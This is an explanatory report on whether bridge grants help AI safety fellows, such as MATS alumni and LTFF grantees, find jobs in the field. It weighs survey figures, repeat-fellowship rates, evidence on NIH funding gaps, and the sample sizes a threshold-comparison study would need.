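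Some fellows create jobs instead of competing for them, but they are rare. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research after MATS, and one organization like that could employ more people than a round of bridge grants supports. His own grant came before the fellowship, though, so it was not a bridge grant.

Independent research can also be valuable whether or not it leads to a job. Zhang and colleagues described a $40,000, six-month LTFF stipend for Logan Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding interpretable features inside a neural network. His work turned out to be quite similar to research that Anthropic later published to great interest. Zhang and colleagues believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported in this area. The similarity is good evidence that the fund had picked a promising topic. But if Anthropic would have done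 the work anyway, the field mostly gained an earlier start and some trained researchers.

The Long-Term Future Fund didn't treat this kind of grant as an easy decision. Its post *The Grant Decision Boundary* gave fictionalized versions of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected over a six-month period, including one for a six-month stipend to continue independent AI safety research.

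## What the evidence shows on the points in dispute

Supporters of bridge grants expect most recipients to find work in AI safety, while critics expect many of them to end up applying for funding again. The 36 fellows in the 2024 MATS extension are the best group for checking this, because all of them needed outside funding to join.

### Jobs after the 2024 extension

The extension ended in late July 2024. By early December, 18 of the 36 fellows had answered MATS's follow-up questions. Eleven of those 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety and four were doing some safety-related work. The other three had no paid position.

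Established organizations had hired only a few of the 18, and MATS gives two figures. In the summary of its retrospective, MATS wrote that 6% were working at technical safety organizations, which would be one person. Later it wrote that about 17% had found work at established organizations, which would be three. The higher figure may include jobs outside safety, since one fellow had taken a non-safety technical role at a leading AI company.

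Six of the 18 were doing independent research, four were in PhD programs, and one had co-founded an organization, Decode Research. MATS did not count the independent researchers as unemployed, so its unemployment figure would leave out a fellow who went from one grant to the next. Such a fellow is still doing safety research, as supporters of bridge funding hope, but hasn't found the job the first grant was meant to lead to.

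The follow-up is also a rough check on Putz's guess that most recipients of Open Philanthropy's grants find paid positions in under a year. Eight of the 18 had a lasting position by December, eight months after the extension began, using the higher figure for jobs and counting the PhDs and the new organization. That is a little under half with four months of the year left, so the guess could easily be right.

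Several fellows had tried to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do this and succeeded. At least one who had aimed for such a company was unemployed. By contrast, Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows from its own fellowship later joined the company full-time to work on safety. Anthropic's researchers mentor those fellows for four months, so the company has already seen them work when it decides whom to hire. A fellow who wants a job at a particular company may therefore gain more from a few months with its staff than from a bridge grant of the same length.

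Three of the 18 fellows who answered were unemployed (17%), but with so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 39%. That range is valid only if the fellows who answered are similar to those who didn't. Unemployment across all 36 could be anywhere from 8%, if everyone who didn't answer had work, to 58%, if none of them did.

MATS described unemployment among its fellows as a partial failure of its process for preparing them to leave. It cited weak backup plans, the difficulty of moving from a supervised program to a job in industry, and gaps in technical skill or research experience. It also acknowledged that there were fewer safety jobs than interested researchers, which supports the critics. Funding more months of living costs could help a fellow build skills, but it wouldn't fix a weak backup plan or create more safety jobs.

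### What the 80% figure includes

Results from MATS's broader surveys look better. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It reported that 78% of the 72 respondents (a 46% response rate) were working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. This includes 49% who were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and 29% who were doing alignment research independently.

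Even the 49% includes internships as well as permanent jobs. MATS also found that 54% of respondents had got past the first round of interviews for at least one job. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If those who gave no details accepted offers at the same rate, about 25 of the 72 respondents had taken a job this way. One respondent had been applying for AI safety posts for years and found short-term grants "too stressful for me now that I've tried it".

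In its call for the autumn 2026 program, MATS said that 80% of its pre-2025 graduates were working in AI safety or security. It gave no breakdown, so the figure may or may not include independent research. The 78% figure from 2024 did include it, and a reader comparing the two could easily assume that four in five alumni have been hired.

In an earlier call, MATS wrote that the 80% included more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, RAND and other organizations. MATS had trained about 450 people by then, and some of them graduated in 2025 or later, so more than 44% of those who graduated before 2025 were working at organizations. MATS alumni therefore seem to do fairly well once they have had a year or more to find work.

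The cutoff matters because recent fellows may still be on an extension, working on AI safety while the program pays them. In its call for summer 2026, MATS applied the figure of about 80% to alumni in general, without the cutoff, and also reported that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension.

None of these figures separates alumni who had a bridge grant from those who went straight into a job. People who are doing well may also be more willing to answer. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of a 2025 alumni survey with 123 replies, describes the sample as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni. MATS asked respondents whether they received funding after the program, but the analysis doesn't compare the later careers of those who did and those who didn't.

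### Fellows who do a second fellowship

If there are too few jobs, some fellows may go from one program to another instead of finding work. For *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go?*, Christopher Clay checked the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships that could lead directly to a job, and found that 72 of them (11.1%) had done another fellowship afterwards. The rate was 20.2% for ERA (17 of 84) and 6.9% for MATS (15 of 218).

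Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the MATS extension might, since it lets most fellows continue with pay without joining a new program. The low MATS rate therefore doesn't show that its fellows find jobs sooner. Thirteen people in the dataset had moved directly between ERA and GovAI, in either direction, and six between ERA and MATS.

The true rates are probably higher, because the dataset includes people who were still in their fellowship and couldn't have done a later one yet. If, for illustration, they made up a fifth of the profiles, the rate among people who had finished would be about 14% instead of 11.1%. Clay estimated that the profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni. One reader suggested that some of the missing MATS alumni had left AI safety and no longer listed the program, while others were senior and wanted fewer messages from strangers.

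Clay thought so many second fellowships didn't seem very efficient. Another reader, who had found that on average 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, compared repeating a fellowship to doing several internships before graduating. That reply is reasonable, because someone who needs six months of mentoring to become employable may have to get it from two three-month programs. The second program can also introduce them to a new research area and new possible references.

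But some fellows may return mainly for the stipend, as a third reader wondered. A bridge grant could be better for them, since it would pay their rent without taking a mentor's time or a place someone new could have. Clay's dataset doesn't record bridge grants, so it can't show how many fellows return for the stipend or whether a grant would have kept them out of a second program. It only weakly supports the queue argument. Most people listed no second fellowship, but a former fellow who spent a year applying for jobs wouldn't appear as a repeat fellow.

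Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni across the nine programs were still working in AI safety. Clay used AI tools and personal judgment to decide who counted, and advised readers to treat the result as rough. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of what people in the field have written about hiring, also cautions that MATS, which is prestigious, may place its fellows better than other programs do, and that the share of fellows who stay in the field could be lower for short or remote programs.

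### Whether recipients would have left without the money

No published study appears to compare fellows who got a bridge grant with similar fellows who didn't, but funders report on individual grantees. Zhang and colleagues describe a student named Gabe who used an LTFF grant to spend more time on research and schoolwork instead of taking part-time jobs. He produced several publications, got into four of the six PhD programs he applied to, and graduated early enough that he didn't need all the money. It sounds like a good grant, but he might have got into a PhD program without it.

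The closest evidence comes from biomedical research. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to a laboratory's staff when grant money arrives late. They looked at R01s, the most common research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An R01 usually lasts four or five years, after which the lab's head can apply to renew it. The study includes only grants that the NIH renewed, but about a fifth of them still had a funding gap of more than 30 days, and half of those gaps lasted longer than 88 days.

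Tham and colleagues linked grant spending records from 33 universities to US tax and earnings records, which let them follow about 4,200 people in 600 labs with a single R01 and 13,500 people in 1,200 labs with several. They used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in employment in labs without a funding gap from the change over the same period in labs with one. The result is the effect of the gap, provided that employment in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. This is plausible because careers in the two groups had followed similar trends before the grants ran out.

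In the single-grant labs, a funding gap raised the chance that someone had no US earnings by 3 percentage points, and the effect lasted for at least five years. The share without US earnings rose by about 8 points in labs without a gap, so a gap made the increase almost 40% larger. The effect was largest for postdocs and graduate students, at 6.1 points. There was no clear effect on faculty or on people in labs with several grants, which could often pay staff from another grant.

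Tham and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the postdocs and students whom the funding gaps pushed out of US employment had left the country, and nearly all published less. These findings support the claim that a short gap can drive some junior researchers out of a field for years. But staff of interrupted labs who left universities mostly did so earlier than they would have otherwise. Within about two years, staff of uninterrupted labs were just as likely to have left. Cai and Hazell similarly thought their grants had mainly sped up their careers.

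Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that bridge money has to come quickly to help. Some universities offered bridge funding, but lab heads told the researchers that it was usually too small to keep people on. A grants administrator said universities were more likely to pay for one-time purchases, such as equipment, than for salaries. The study therefore measures the harm from losing money and can't show how well a generous bridge would have worked.

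New fellows differ from the staff of established labs in important ways. Three months' pay might have been enough to save a postdoc's post in an interrupted lab, because the postdoc already had a job, a supervisor and a project that the NIH was about to renew. A fellow has no post to save, and three months' pay may run out before anyone makes an offer. But a fellow also has no employer who can find the money elsewhere, so a gap might drive out more fellows than postdocs. A fellow who leaves AI safety for an ordinary software job would still have US earnings, and so would look like a success in the tax records.

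Still, keeping one researcher could be expensive. If a gap pushed out 6.1% of fellows and a bridge grant prevented all of those losses, a funder would need about 16 grants to keep one researcher. At the MATS extension rate, 16 three-month grants cost about $370,000. The estimate for postdocs and students is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval corresponds to a range of about 9 to 67 grants. The other recipients would also get something from the money, such as a finished paper or a less anxious job search.

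### Comparing applicants near the threshold

A funder could get a much better answer by comparing applicants it barely accepted with applicants it barely rejected. Two people with nearly the same score should have similar prospects apart from the grant, whereas the best and worst applicants differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. If the barely accepted group were much more likely to be working in AI safety a year or two later, the money would be the most likely reason.

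According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, published in August 2023, one manager assessed each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add scores. The fund approved applications whose average score passed a threshold. Managers scored most carefully near the threshold, because they mainly wanted to know whether an application was above or below it.

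The threshold also rose, from 2.0 before November 2022 to 2.5 until July 2023, and to 2.9 by that August. Linch Zhang, one of the fund's managers, described a common kind of borderline applicant as someone finishing or just out of a top university who wants to do independent research. Such a person might, for example, ask for 6 to 12 months of living costs for a project that excited their mentor but not the fund. Zhang thought a typical application of this kind would score just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. The fund would probably have funded such a person in October 2022 and turned down a similar one the next spring. Many former fellows would fit that description.

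Comparing those two periods directly could be misleading because FTX collapsed in November 2022 and other funding and jobs became scarcer at the same time. Comparing people who applied in the same months under the same threshold would avoid most of that problem.

The Long-Term Future Fund's 2024 list of borderline applications shows that there were similar applicants to compare, but the fund didn't reveal which ones had succeeded. An earlier list of narrow rejections, from November 2023, included a request for $50,000 to support an experienced software engineer through a six-month move into technical AI safety. To make the comparison, a researcher would need the fund's records and permission to contact people it had turned down.

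The follow-up should record paid jobs, independent research and PhDs separately, so that a second grant doesn't count as a job. It should also record other funding, because many applicants rejected by one funder get money from another, which would make a grant's effect look smaller than it is. A funder starting now could get even better evidence by choosing at random among applicants too close to the threshold to separate, because those funded and those rejected would then differ only by chance.

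The main obstacle is numbers. Suppose that 40% of rejected applicants find a job in the field and that a grant raises this to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 95

A study comparing grantees with rejected applicants would need about 95 replies per group to detect a 20-point difference. BlueDot's 84 Career Transition Grants wouldn't be enough, even if every recipient were a former fellow close to the funding threshold. If only half the people replied, as in the MATS follow-up, the study would have to contact about 190 people per group. If half the rejected applicants found equivalent money elsewhere, that half would do as well as the grantees, so the difference would shrink to 10 points and the study would need about 385 replies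 per group.

An effect as small as the one on postdocs and students would be even harder to detect. If 80% of fellows would stay in the field anyway and a grant raised that by 6.1 points, a study would need about 590 funded applicants and 590 rejected ones to detect the difference. No single funder is likely to have that many applicants near its threshold, so BlueDot, Coefficient Giving and EA Funds would have to pool their records and track rejected applicants as carefully as funded ones.
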